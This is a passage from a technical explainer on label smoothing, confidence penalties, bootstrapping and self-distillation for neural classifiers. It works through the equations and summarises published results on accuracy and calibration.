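The right-hand side is the same for every wrong class, so they all get the same probability, p_other. For the labelled class y, the condition is

ln p_y = −H − 1/β + 1/(βp_y)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

p_y ln(p_y/p_other) = 1/β

Substituting label smoothing's ten-class optimum at ε = 0.1 (probabilities of 0.91 and 0.01) gives 0.91 × ln 91 = 4.10, so the confidence penalty has the same optimum when β is about 1/4.10 = 0.24. All ten probabilities then match, because both methods divide the remaining probability equally among the other classes. With β = 0.1, the optimal confidence is 0.9996, so the confidence penalty is weaker than label smoothing when both coefficients are 0.1.

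| Classes, K | β that matches ε = 0.1 | Best confidence at β = 0.1 | Best confidence at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.99995 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.9996 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.996 | 0.28 |
| 1000 | 0.12 | 0.968 | 0.18 |
| 50,000 | 0.085 | 0.81 | 0.11 |

Unlike the ceiling on confidence under label smoothing, the ceiling under a confidence penalty keeps falling as the number of classes, K, grows, because the maximum entropy grows with K. A penalty weight β that works for ten classes may therefore be far too strong for a language model's vocabulary.

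Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Regularization and Chinese Text Recognition*, derived the same formula and tested it on a network that recognises 3,665 Chinese characters. They trained it at several strengths and calculated the typical probability of the correct character from the final training loss:

| β | Predicted probability | Measured probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.9999 | 0.941 |
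| 0.1 | 0.930 | 0.906 |
| 0.2 | 0.585 | 0.553 |
| 0.7 | 0.208 | 0.184 |

The measured values are always somewhat lower, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to imperfect fitting. The gap is larger at β = 0.06, probably because a ceiling so close to 1 has little influence and the network's ability to fit the data matters more.

### When the labels disagree

Now suppose there are two classes and the first is correct with probability η. If the model gives it probability p, the expected loss is

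−η ln p − (1−η) ln(1−p) − βH(p)

The derivative of the entropy with respect to p is ln((1−p)/p). Setting the derivative of the loss to zero and multiplying by p(1−p) gives

η = p + βp(1−p) ln(p/(1−p))

The last term is how far the prediction falls below the true probability. This equation has no simple solution for p but is easy to solve numerically. The last column below uses β = 0.36, which matches smoothing at ε = 0.1 when the label is certain.

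| True probability, η | Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Penalty, β = 0.1 | Penalty, β = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.590 | 0.591 | 0.574 |
| 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.730 |
| 0.90 | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.820 |
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 0.983 | 0.930 |
| 1.00 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.950 |

At η = 0.8, the matched penalty lowers the prediction by 0.070 and smoothing lowers it by 0.030. Smoothing changes the prediction most when the label is certain, while the matched penalty's effect is largest at a true probability of about 0.90 and shrinks above that. A penalty with β = 0.1 lowers the prediction nearly as much as smoothing does when the true probability is 0.8, but barely changes it when the label is certain. No single conversion between ε and β therefore works for all data.

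The thresholded penalty would avoid much of this distortion. A two-class prediction of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.20. With Γ = 0.20 and β of at least 0.36, the best prediction when the label is certain would still be 0.95. A prediction of 0.8 has an entropy of 0.50, which is above the threshold, so it would not be penalized, and the best prediction for a true probability of 0.8 would stay at 0.8.

The two methods also give different probabilities to classes that never appear as labels. Suppose there are ten classes, and half the labels are one class and half are another. Smoothing at ε = 0.1 still gives each of the remaining eight classes a probability of 0.01. The penalty at β = 0.24 gives each of them about 0.006, because ln pᵢ = −H − 1/β for these classes, so their probability falls as the total entropy H rises.

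These differences may help explain why the two methods work well together. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained networks with smoothing at 0.05, a penalty at 0.1, or both. On data that differed from the training set, the combination had the lowest calibration error before recalibration on seven of eight datasets, compared with all the other losses they tested. However, they kept the strengths fixed, so the combination also regularised most strongly, and a higher strength of one method alone might have done as well. After they recalibrated the trained models, no loss was consistently better than plain cross-entropy.

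### Results on images, text and speech

Pereyra and colleagues compared the two methods on six benchmarks and tuned the strength for each. The two text tasks are measured by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per word (lower is better), and *BLEU*, the overlap with human translations (higher is better).

| Task and measure | Neither method | Smoothing | Penalty | Best ε | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
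| MNIST digits, error | 1.28 ± 0.06% | 1.23 ± 0.06% | 1.17 ± 0.06% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 images, error | 7.04% | 6.89% | 6.77% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Penn Treebank text, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| English–German translation, BLEU | 23.41 ± 0.04 | 23.52 ± 0.03 | 23.4 ± 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| TIMIT speech, phoneme error | 23.2 ± 0.4% | 21.6 ± 0.2% | 22.0 ± 0.4% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Wall Street Journal speech, word error | 14.2% | 11.3% | 12.7% | not given | not given |

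Most of these models also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On MNIST, dropout was an alternative to label smoothing and the confidence penalty, and the differences between the three methods are about the size of the reported error estimates. On CIFAR-10, the penalty beat smoothing by 0.12 points, but the results have no error estimates and come from training without data augmentation. With augmentation, neither the penalty nor dropout helped.

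In translation, both methods added over one BLEU point to a model without dropout, but dropout alone added more than two. With dropout, smoothing added about 0.1 points and the penalty added nothing measurable. On TIMIT, both methods clearly helped, and the difference between them is within the error. The Wall Street Journal results favour smoothing more strongly, although each is an average of only two runs. A variant that smooths towards the overall frequency of each symbol had the lowest word error rate there, 11.0%.

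The penalty's clearest advantage is in language modelling, where it lowered perplexity by 3.7 points, compared with 1.8 for smoothing. But the penalty's strength, β = 2, is puzzling. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the formula for the optimum implies that this strength limits even a fully predictable word to a probability of about 0.075. Such a low ceiling should raise perplexity, which depends directly on the probabilities. The code may have scaled β differently from the published formula.

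The best ε was 0.1 on both image datasets, while the best β was 1.0 on one and 0.1 on the other. Both datasets have ten classes, so these values of β correspond to confidence ceilings of 0.48 and 0.9996, and accuracy evidently did not depend much on the ceiling.

Adaimi and colleagues found larger gains in re-identification, the task of recognising the same person or vehicle across cameras. The task involves many classes, few images of each and many lookalikes. On Market-1501, a pedestrian dataset, mean average precision (a measure of how highly the correct matches rank) was 70.7% with plain cross-entropy, 76.7% with label smoothing and 78.2% with the confidence penalty. On MSMT17, a larger pedestrian dataset, it was 31.8%, 36.9% and 39.3%. Smoothing did best on vehicles filmed from a drone. The researchers tuned the learning rate and loss weights separately for each method, so some of the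 differences may come from tuning.

### One family of penalties

In their translation experiment, Pereyra and colleagues searched very coarsely for a good penalty, trying only β = 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 word pieces, the confidence ceiling is 0.22 even at β = 0.5, compared with 0.90 for label smoothing at ε = 0.1.

Meister and colleagues made a fairer comparison by placing both methods on a continuous scale. They add β times the following divergence to the ordinary loss:

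J_α = [H((1−α)u + αp) − (1−α)H(u) − αH(p)] / (α(1−α))

This measures how much more entropy a mixture of u and p has than the two distributions have on average. As α approaches 0, J_α becomes KL(p‖u), the confidence penalty. As α approaches 1, it becomes KL(u‖p), label smoothing. In between lie regularisers that nobody had tried, such as the one at α = 0.5, which is four times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. (Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, adds another relative. Swapping the order of a logarithm and an average in the penalty's loss gives the variational information bottleneck, a method that limits how much a network keeps of its input.)

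They then trained many translation models with different values of α and β. The table gives BLEU for Transformers, with entropy in brackets as a fraction of its maximum:

| Dataset | No regularisation | Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Smoothing, tuned | Penalty, tuned | Best α found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT'14, German–English | 31.1 (0.11) | 31.3 (0.23) | 31.7 (0.38) | 31.6 (0.55) | 32.0 (0.47) |
| IWSLT'14, German–English | 35.7 (0.10) | 36.9 (0.18) | 37.2 (0.40) | 37.5 (0.81) | 37.5 (0.56) |
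| TED talks, French–English | 35.2 (0.15) | 36.5 (0.18) | 37.5 (0.47) | 37.4 (0.86) | 37.6 (0.37) |

Tuning the smoothing strength raised scores by 0.3 to 1.0 points over the usual ε = 0.1. Tuned smoothing and a tuned penalty differed by at most 0.3 points, and scores typically varied by less than 0.1 between random seeds. On news summarisation, the two methods had the same score and nearly equal entropies, at 0.20 and 0.19.

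Meister and colleagues conclude that there is nothing special about label smoothing and that the trained model's entropy matters more than the choice of regulariser. Whatever the value of α, BLEU rose with entropy up to a point and then fell. In their IWSLT'14 models, the normalised mutual information (how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another) was about 0.25 between entropy and BLEU, but only 0.05 between α and BLEU.

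Matching the entropy of two models removes most of the difference between the methods, but the choice of α still has some effect. A permutation test rejected the hypothesis that α is irrelevant once entropy is known (p < 0.05). BLEU began to decline at lower entropies for models near the smoothing end of the scale than for those near the penalty end. This fits the table, where the best penalty always has a much higher entropy than the best smoothing.

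The two methods still differ in how many words a model practically rules out. Among models with nearly equal entropy, those trained with the penalty gave 54% of words a probability below e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.00005), compared with 38% for smoothing. Below e⁻¹⁵, the figures were 0.7% and 0.0%. Meister and colleagues prefer the penalty partly for this reason. However, the penalty merely discourages near-zero probabilities less strongly than smoothing does, and its optimum still gives every word some probability.

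They also found the penalty easier to tune, because a wider range of β gave nearly the best BLEU. Part of that advantage may come from a difference in scale, since when predictions are confident, the same change in β alters the loss much less under the bounded KL(p‖u) than under KL(u‖p).

High entropy did little harm in these experiments because the models chose translations by searching for the most probable words, and that search depends more on how words rank than on their exact probabilities. When Meister and colleagues instead sampled words at random from a convolutional model's predictions, BLEU fell from 26.0 in the lowest entropy band to 1.5 in the highest. BLEU stayed between 32.8 and 33.6 when they always took the most probable word.

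## What happens when a model's own predictions are mixed into its labels?

Label correction trains a model on the target (1−ε)q + εp, where q is the given label and p is the model's current prediction. If an annotator labelled a photograph of a fox "cat", but the model has learned from other photographs to predict "fox", the target moves part of the way towards "fox". This usually raises the model's confidence, but the effect depends on how the training code treats p in the target.

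### Soft and hard bootstrapping

Reed, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, proposed the method for datasets with wrong or missing labels. A wrong label usually conflicts with what the model has learned from similar images, so they move the target part of the way from the label towards the model's prediction. Better targets improve the model, and its predictions then improve the targets. Reed and colleagues warn that the model could become a "delusional agent" if the targets give too little weight to the labels.

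The *soft* form mixes the whole prediction p into the label, while the *hard* form mixes in h, a one-hot vector for the model's top class. In Reed and colleagues' formulas, β is the weight on the label, so ε = 1−β. Suppose the model predicts (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) for cat, dog and fox, but the annotator wrote "dog". At ε = 0.2, the soft target is (0.133, 0.849, 0.018) and the hard target is (0.2, 0.8, 0).

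Dividing the logits by a temperature T before computing the mixed-in prediction gives the soft form at T = 1 and approaches the hard form as T falls to 0. Reed and colleagues multiply by T instead, so their hard form is at T = ∞. They tested only the soft and hard forms.

Their first experiment corrupted the labels of MNIST digits with a fixed permutation, so that a given digit always turned into the same wrong one. They started from a network trained in the ordinary way and then continued with bootstrapping. The best settings were ε = 0.2 for the hard form and ε = 0.05 for the soft form. Hard bootstrapping helped a great deal, and came close to a more elaborate method that learns the pattern of errors explicitly. Soft bootstrapping was only slightly better than ordinary training. The other tasks gave the following results:

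| Task and measure | Ordinary training | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotions, accuracy | 85.3% | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Person detection, average precision | 30.9% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Person detection, recall at 60% precision | 14.3% | 42.8% | 43.9% |
| Detection of 200 kinds of object, mean average precision | 39.8% | not given | 40.3% |

Bootstrapping produces large gains in person detection because annotators leave many people unmarked, and ordinary training penalises the network for finding them. An existing method, which ignores the loss at the network's four most confident locations, reached an average precision of 44.1%. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from no longer penalising correct detections, which does not require bootstrapping.

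### Adding entropy to the loss

Cross-entropy is linear in the target, and the cross-entropy of p with itself is its entropy. The soft loss is therefore

H((1−ε)q + εp, p) = (1−ε)H(q, p) + εH(p)

Soft bootstrapping adds the prediction's entropy to the loss instead of subtracting it as a confidence penalty does, so more spread-out predictions are penalized more. Apart from an overall scale, the soft bootstrapping loss is a confidence penalty with β = −ε/(1−ε). Lu, Xu and He (2023), in *Rethinking Label Refurbishment*, derive the same entropy term and also train with a negative confidence penalty to get the opposite of the penalty's usual effect.

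Using the entropy gradient from the previous section, the gradient of the soft loss is

∂L/∂zᵢ = (1−ε)(pᵢ − qᵢ) − εpᵢ(ln pᵢ + H)

For the correctly labelled cat photograph at ε = 0.1, this gives (−0.330, 0.234, 0.095), close to the one-hot gradient of (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). The difference grows with confidence. If the correct logit exceeds all the others by the same margin M, the gradient on it is (1−ε) + εp_yM times the one-hot gradient, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. At ε = 0.1 and M = 10, the factor is about 1.9. Both terms of the loss reach zero only at full confidence, so the loss puts no upper limit on the margin, and the model approaches certainty faster than it would with one-hot labels.

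Now take two classes, with the first correct with probability η. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

η = p − (ε/(1−ε)) p(1−p) ln(p/(1−p))

This is the confidence penalty's equation with the sign of the correction reversed. For the hard form, the best prediction is (1−ε)η + ε if the model already favours the first class.

| True probability, η | Soft, ε = 0.05 | Soft, ε = 0.1 | Soft, ε = 0.2 | Hard, ε = 0.2 |
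|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 0.60 | 0.605 | 0.612 | 0.631 | 0.680 |
| 0.80 | 0.812 | 0.825 | 0.855 | 0.840 |
| 0.90 | 0.910 | 0.920 | 0.939 | 0.920 |
| 0.99 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When the true probability is 0.8, an ideal model trained with ordinary cross-entropy predicts 0.8. Soft bootstrapping at ε = 0.2 raises that prediction to about 0.855, making the model overconfident by 0.055. At ε = 0.05, the strength that worked best for Reed and colleagues, the prediction rises by only 0.012, which may be one reason soft bootstrapping had so little effect in their tests.

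Above ε = 0.5, the soft form pushes predictions away from 0.5 even when the labels are evenly split. At ε = 0.6, a true probability of 0.5 leads to a prediction of about 0.835 for whichever class already had the higher predicted probability.

### Minimum-entropy regularisation

Reed and colleagues trace the entropy term to earlier work on learning from partly labelled data. In 2005, Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, started from the observation that unlabelled examples are most useful when the classes overlap little. Where that holds, a good model should be certain about most of them. They therefore minimise

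Σ_labelled H(q, p) + λ Σ_unlabelled H(p)

The second sum favours models whose decision boundary runs through regions with few examples, since predictions near a boundary have high entropy. At λ = 1, the formula matches the objective of *self-training*, in which a model assigns labels to new examples and then learns from them. Grandvalet and Bengio expected smaller values of λ to work better because smaller values limit the influence of the unlabelled data.

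They tested the idea with logistic regression on two artificial classes in 50 dimensions. Averaged over 75 combinations of class overlap and sample size, the error rate was 14.9% without the unlabelled examples and 14.1% with them. Knowing all the labels would have lowered it to 10.4%. On photographs of seven facial expressions, the error rate fell from 53.6% to 52.0%, a difference within the reported uncertainty.

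Grandvalet and Bengio also tested data in which the true boundary cut through the middle of each cluster, which violated the assumption of well-separated classes. The values of λ, the weight on the entropy term, selected by cross-validation were then close to zero, and the unlabelled data did no harm. Bootstrapping with a fixed ε lacks this safeguard unless someone tunes ε on reliable labels. It also applies the entropy term to labelled examples, whereas Grandvalet and Bengio apply it only to unlabelled ones, because a trusted label already determines the class.

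### Treating the prediction as a constant

Wang, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *ProSelfLC*, write the confidence penalty in the same style as label correction, as cross-entropy against the target

(1−ε)q − εp

This corresponds to β = ε/(1−ε). For the cat photograph at ε = 0.1, the target is (0.833, −0.024, −0.009). It has negative entries and sums to 0.8, so it is not a probability distribution, but the loss it defines is still usable. Wang and colleagues incorrectly treat it as equivalent to a target with 1−ε on the label and zero elsewhere. Cross-entropy against that target is the ordinary loss multiplied by 1−ε, so it does not penalise confidence.

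Both targets contain p, which depends on the weights that training is adjusting. Software for training networks can either follow that dependence when it computes the gradient or apply a *stop-gradient*, which treats the p in the target as a fixed number. For any constant target t, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ Σₖ tₖ − tᵢ

The label-correction target sums to 1, which gives

pᵢ − (1−ε)qᵢ − εpᵢ = (1−ε)(pᵢ − qᵢ)

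The confidence-penalty target sums to 1−2ε, which gives

(1−2ε)pᵢ − (1−ε)qᵢ + εpᵢ = (1−ε)(pᵢ − qᵢ)

The two gradients are identical, although one method should raise confidence and the other should lower it. For the cat photograph at ε = 0.1, both are (−0.301, 0.220, 0.081), which is 0.9 times the one-hot gradient. A stop-gradient therefore turns both methods into plain cross-entropy with a smaller step. In plain gradient descent, a higher learning rate could offset the smaller step. Optimisers such as Adam mostly cancel it automatically because they rescale each gradient by its recent size. Any weight decay in the loss becomes slightly stronger relative to the cross-entropy term.

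At ε = 1, the gradient vanishes. Ignoring the four most confident locations in person detection is an example of this because, as Reed and colleagues point out, it amounts to replacing the targets at those locations with the model's predictions.

Label correction changes confidence only if it lets gradients through p, sharpens p before mixing it in, or takes p from another model or an earlier point in training. Sharpening works even with a stop-gradient because the sharpened p differs from the current prediction. At T = 0.5, the cat prediction becomes (0.867, 0.117, 0.016), and the gradient at ε = 0.1 becomes (−0.321, 0.233, 0.088), a stronger push towards "cat" than without sharpening. The hard form is the extreme case of sharpening, and its gradient is the same with or without a stop-gradient because a small change in the logits does not change the top class.

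### What published code does

Reed and colleagues are ambiguous about whether gradients pass through the model's prediction p in the soft form. They describe generating new targets for each batch from the current state of the model, which suggests that p is treated as a constant. But they also call the result equivalent to minimum-entropy regularisation, which is true only if gradients pass through p.

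Both readings appear in *Bootstrapped binary cross entropy Loss in pytorch*, a thread on the forum of the PyTorch software library. The code in the first post builds the soft target and then detaches it, PyTorch's term for a stop-gradient. The poster suspects a mistake because the target depends on the prediction. A reply gives a version that adds −p ln p to the loss directly, so gradients do pass through p. With the default β = 0.95 in both functions, the first only shrinks the step by 5%, while the second also rewards confidence. The two hard versions have the same effect as each other.

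Wang and colleagues' results on correctly labelled data give indirect evidence about their own code. They fixed the random seed and used the same ε for both methods:

| Dataset and method | ε = 0.125 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, soft bootstrapping | 68.9% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-100, confidence penalty | 69.5% | 69.3% | 68.7% |
| ImageNet, soft bootstrapping | 75.7% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
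| ImageNet, confidence penalty | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.6% |

If both methods had used a stop-gradient, their training runs would have been nearly identical, so gradients probably passed through p in at least one of them. Ordinary cross-entropy reached 69.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 75.5% on ImageNet. Soft bootstrapping made little difference to accuracy at any strength, even when its target weighted the prediction and the label equally.

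### When a model can hold on to a wrong class

Label correction is meant to keep a model from fitting wrong labels, but it can also keep the model from fitting correct ones. The following calculation uses a single example with two classes to show whether a model that favours the unlabelled class can keep doing so indefinitely. Let p be the probability the model gives to that class.

In the hard form, the target for the unlabelled class is ε as long as the model favours that class. The gradient is then p − ε, where p is the predicted probability of that class, so p settles at ε if ε is above 0.5. If ε is below 0.5, p falls until the labelled class becomes more probable, and the target then becomes one-hot.

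In the soft form with full gradients, the condition for a resting point other than p = 0 is

(1−p) ln(p/(1−p)) = (1−ε)/ε

The left-hand side has a maximum of 0.278, reached at p = 0.78. A solution therefore exists only if (1−ε)/ε is at most 0.278, so ε must be at least 0.78. At ε = 0.8, for example, the solutions are p = 0.69 and p = 0.87. A model that starts below 0.69 ends up fitting the label, while one that starts above it moves to 0.87 and stays there.

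In the soft form with a stop-gradient, the gradient is (1−ε)p, which is positive for any ε below 1, so the model always moves towards the label, only more slowly. Sharpening the predictions makes it possible again for the model to stop before it reaches the label. At T = 0.5, the resting points satisfy p = εp_T, where p_T is the sharpened probability, and they exist once ε reaches 0.83.

| Form of label correction | Smallest ε at which a wrong class can persist | Where the prediction settles at ε = 0.9 |
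|---|---|---|
| Hard | just above 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Soft, full gradient | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Soft, stop-gradient, T = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Soft, stop-gradient | none below 1 | gives in to the label |

Reed and colleagues' best settings, 0.2 and 0.05, are far below these thresholds, so bootstrapping alone could not have stopped the network from fitting a wrong label on any single example in their experiments. But a network uses the same weights for all examples, so training on many correctly labelled foxes can keep its prediction for a mislabelled fox correct, particularly if bootstrapping weakens the wrong label's effect. Shared weights can also spread errors from one example to others. Lu and colleagues found that soft bootstrapping began to underfit above ε = 0.7 on images with wrong labels, and they attribute this to the delusional agent described in the original warning. Their best values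 were 0.6 to 0.7, much higher than Reed and colleagues' 0.05.

### ProSelfLC: trust that grows during training

A fixed ε gives the same weight to a prediction from the first minutes of training as to one from the end. Reed and colleagues suggested changing the weight over time, and Wang and colleagues built their method, ProSelfLC, around this idea. It relies on the finding that deep networks learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. For each example, the method goes through four steps:

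1. Compute a *global trust*, g = 1/(1 + exp(−B(t/Γ − 0.5))), where t is the current step, Γ is the total number of steps and B sets how abruptly trust rises. It is always 0.5 halfway through training.
2. Compute a *local trust*, l = 1 − H(p)/ln K, which is 0 for a uniform prediction and 1 for a certain one.
3. Multiply the two to get ε = g × l.
4. Train on (1−ε)q + εp.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a prediction of (0.95, 0.01, 0.04) for an example whose label is the third class. If the classes are cat, dog and fox, the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, but the label is "fox". At ε = 0.8, the target becomes (0.76, 0.008, 0.232), so "cat" replaces "fox" as the most likely class.

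That ε is about as high as the method allows, because the prediction has an entropy of 0.224 and hence a local trust of 0.797. If the model made the same prediction throughout training, with B = 10, the target would change as follows:

| Training completed | Global trust | ε | Target for "cat" | Target for "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.986 |
| 25% | 0.076 | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.942 |
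| 50% | 0.500 | 0.398 | 0.378 | 0.618 |
| 75% | 0.924 | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.293 |
| 100% | 0.993 | 0.791 | 0.752 | 0.240 |

The target's top class switches to "cat" after about 57% of training. An uncertain prediction such as (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) never changes the target's top class, because its local trust is 0.24 and ε therefore stays below 0.25 even at the end of training.

Even with the overturned target, the gradient lowers the cat logit, because the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and the target gives it only 0.76. With the target held constant, the gradient is (0.190, 0.002, −0.192), one fifth of its one-hot size. If gradients pass through p but not through ε, the gradient is (0.059, 0.037, −0.096). In both cases, training on this example still pushes the model away from "cat", but less strongly than with the one-hot label, so whether the model keeps its answer depends on its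 other training examples.

A later version of ProSelfLC also sharpens p with a temperature below 1 before mixing it in. When many labels are wrong, a network's confidence tends to be lower than its accuracy before it starts to memorise the errors. Its raw predictions would then produce soft targets even where its answers are right. The lower temperature sharpens those targets, so the method deliberately trains towards low entropy.

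### Targets from an earlier or a different model

A prediction from a model other than the one being trained can also soften the target and lower confidence. In *knowledge distillation*, one model (the student) learns from the predictions of another (the teacher). Wang and colleagues show that a common form of distillation is label correction with the teacher's prediction in place of p. In *self-distillation*, the teacher is an earlier copy of the same model or the model from a previous training run.

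Mixing a fixed teacher's predictions into the labels limits the model's confidence, just as mixing in the uniform distribution does in label smoothing. Suppose an earlier run predicted (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) for the correctly labelled cat photograph. At ε = 0.5, the new model's target is (0.833, 0.122, 0.045), and the loss is lowest when the prediction matches it. Unlike a smoothed label, this target gives "dog" more probability than "fox". But a teacher that has memorised its training set gives nearly one-hot predictions on the same images, so its targets hardly differ from the original labels.

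Kim, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Knowledge Distillation With Progressive Refinement of Targets*, use the model's predictions from the previous epoch. They note that the current epoch's predictions would be useless as a teacher, since a model already agrees with itself. If p′ is the earlier prediction, the gradient is

(1−ε)(pᵢ − qᵢ) + ε(pᵢ − p′ᵢ)

The second term pulls the model's predictions back toward those of the last epoch. If the probability of the correct class has risen from 0.6 to 0.9 since then, the target at ε = 0.5 is 0.8, so training pushes the probability back down toward 0.8. Kim and colleagues increase ε gradually because the model's early predictions are unreliable.

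They also argue that the method gives hard examples relatively more weight. Suppose ε = 0.5 and the model's probability for the correct class has risen from 0.6 to 0.7 on an easy example and from 0.10 to 0.12 on a hard one. The method shrinks the gradient on the correct logit from −0.30 to −0.10 for the easy example, a factor of 0.33, and from −0.88 to −0.43 for the hard one, a factor of 0.49. Both updates are weaker, but the hard example's update shrinks less. In their experiments, models trained with the method were less overconfident on wrong answers than models trained with the alternatives they tested.

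If the teacher is instead the model from the previous epoch, the ceiling on confidence rises each epoch, so mixing in its predictions delays full confidence on a training example but does not prevent it. If the model matched its target exactly each time, the probability it gives to wrong classes would be multiplied by ε each epoch. At ε = 0.8, an initial probability of 0.335 would fall to 0.110 after five epochs and 0.036 after ten.

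The teacher can also be a second network trained at the same time. In *Not All Knowledge Is Created Equal*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) train two networks that exchange targets, but only for examples on which the network supplying the target has low entropy. Each network first corrects its own labels, for example with ProSelfLC, and passes on the corrected version. On correctly labelled CIFAR-100 images, exchanging targets raised accuracy from 75.7% with ProSelfLC alone to 77.3%. The entropy filter discards uncertain predictions, so the exchanged targets are mostly sharp and reinforce confidence, whereas a teacher from an earlier epoch would restrain it.

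## Do softened targets make models better calibrated?

Label smoothing usually brings an image classifier's confidence closer to its accuracy than one-hot training does. Temperature scaling usually works at least as well, without retraining. After temperature scaling, networks trained on one-hot labels are often better calibrated than those trained with label smoothing.

### The 2019 experiments

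Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared smoothing with temperature scaling on two image datasets and on English–German translation. For translation, they measured the calibration of each next token, given a correct translation up to that point. The table shows ECE, with the fitted temperature T or the smoothing strength ε in brackets:

| Task | Network | One-hot | One-hot, then temperature scaling | Smoothing |
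|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 56 layers | 15.0% | 2.1% (T = 1.9) | 2.4% (ε = 0.05) |
| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 2.2% (T = 1.4) | 3.5% (ε = 0.1) |
| Translation | Transformer | 5.6% | 1.8% (T = 1.13) | 1.9% (ε = 0.1) |

Label smoothing cut calibration error by at least half on every task. Temperature scaling did slightly better each time, although two of the differences are too small to mean much, and Müller and colleagues did not tune ε extensively on ImageNet.

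The translation results also show that a low ECE does not guarantee good probabilities. The smoothed model had a higher loss on held-out text than the one-hot model at every temperature tested, yet it produced better translations. Raising the one-hot model's temperature recovered only part of that improvement, so better calibration does not fully explain it.

### Two errors that cancel

How well smoothing cancels the overconfidence that comes from overfitting depends on the network's accuracy. Take the extreme case of a network that is as confident on every test image as its training target allows. Carrell and colleagues' vision transformer came close to this late in training. If the accuracy is a, the signed gap is 1 − a with one-hot labels and

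1 − ε(K−1)/K − a

with smoothed ones. It is zero when ε = (1−a)K/(K−1), which is slightly more than the error rate. For ten classes:

| Accuracy | Gap, one-hot | Gap, ε = 0.1 | ε that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.30 | +0.21 | 0.33 |
| 85% | +0.15 | +0.06 | 0.17 |
| 91% | +0.09 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 97% | +0.03 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| 99% | +0.01 | −0.08 | 0.01 |

At 97% accuracy, smoothing at the usual strength doubles the calibration error and turns overconfidence into underconfidence. If half the images in a dataset are easy and half are hard, an ε that suits the average also makes the network underconfident on the easy half, but leaves it overconfident on the hard half.

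Real networks are less confident on harder images, so they need less smoothing than the table implies, but less accurate networks still need more. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, tried values of ε from 0.01 to 0.09 on four datasets. The best value was 0.01 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs (95% accuracy), and 0.05 on CIFAR-10 (90%). On CIFAR-100 (65%) and a set of newsgroup articles (73%), it was 0.09, the highest they tried. The best ε on CIFAR-10 fell as they increased the number of training images from 3,000 to 40,000. They also found that a small change in ε could raise ECE considerably.

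The lower ceiling on confidence cannot explain the whole effect. In Müller and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, smoothing lowered the ceiling by 5 percentage points, from 1 to 0.95, but ECE fell by 12.6 points. Smaller gaps between logits probably account for the rest. With 100 classes and ε = 0.05, the gap between the correct logit and the others that minimizes the loss is 7.55. Suppose one-hot training would have widened it to 14.3. If the gaps on test images shrink in the same proportion, smoothing has the effect of dividing the logits by 1.9, the temperature Müller and colleagues fitted. A test image with two plausible classes whose logits are 4 apart would then get a confidence of 0.89 instead of 0.98. On this account, smoothing acts partly as a temperature that someone has to choose before training, without knowing how overconfident the network will be.

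### Correcting both networks after training

Wang, Feng and Zhang then asked which networks are best calibrated after temperature scaling. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on the images and a small convolutional network on the articles, five times each. They chose the ε with the lowest ECE on the test data, which favours label smoothing in the comparison before temperature scaling.

| Dataset | One-hot | Smoothing | One-hot, corrected | Smoothing, corrected |
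|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03% | 1.84% | 0.72% (T = 1.82) | 1.35% (T = 1.11) |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43% | 2.72% | 0.95% (T = 2.51) | 2.54% (T = 0.96) |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53% | 2.27% | 1.35% (T = 2.19) | 1.37% (T = 1.04) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82% | 5.85% | 3.11% (T = 4.18) | 5.22% (T = 1.06) |

Before temperature scaling, the smoothed networks are better calibrated on every dataset. Afterwards, the one-hot networks are better on three datasets and level on CIFAR-100. The smoothed networks' temperatures are all close to 1, so their overall confidence is already about right and adjusting the temperature can improve calibration little. The remaining error varies from one prediction to another. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed network is still overconfident after scaling on the images it is least sure of. Wang, Feng and Zhang conclude that smoothing aligns average confidence with average accuracy but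 does not calibrate predictions at a finer level.

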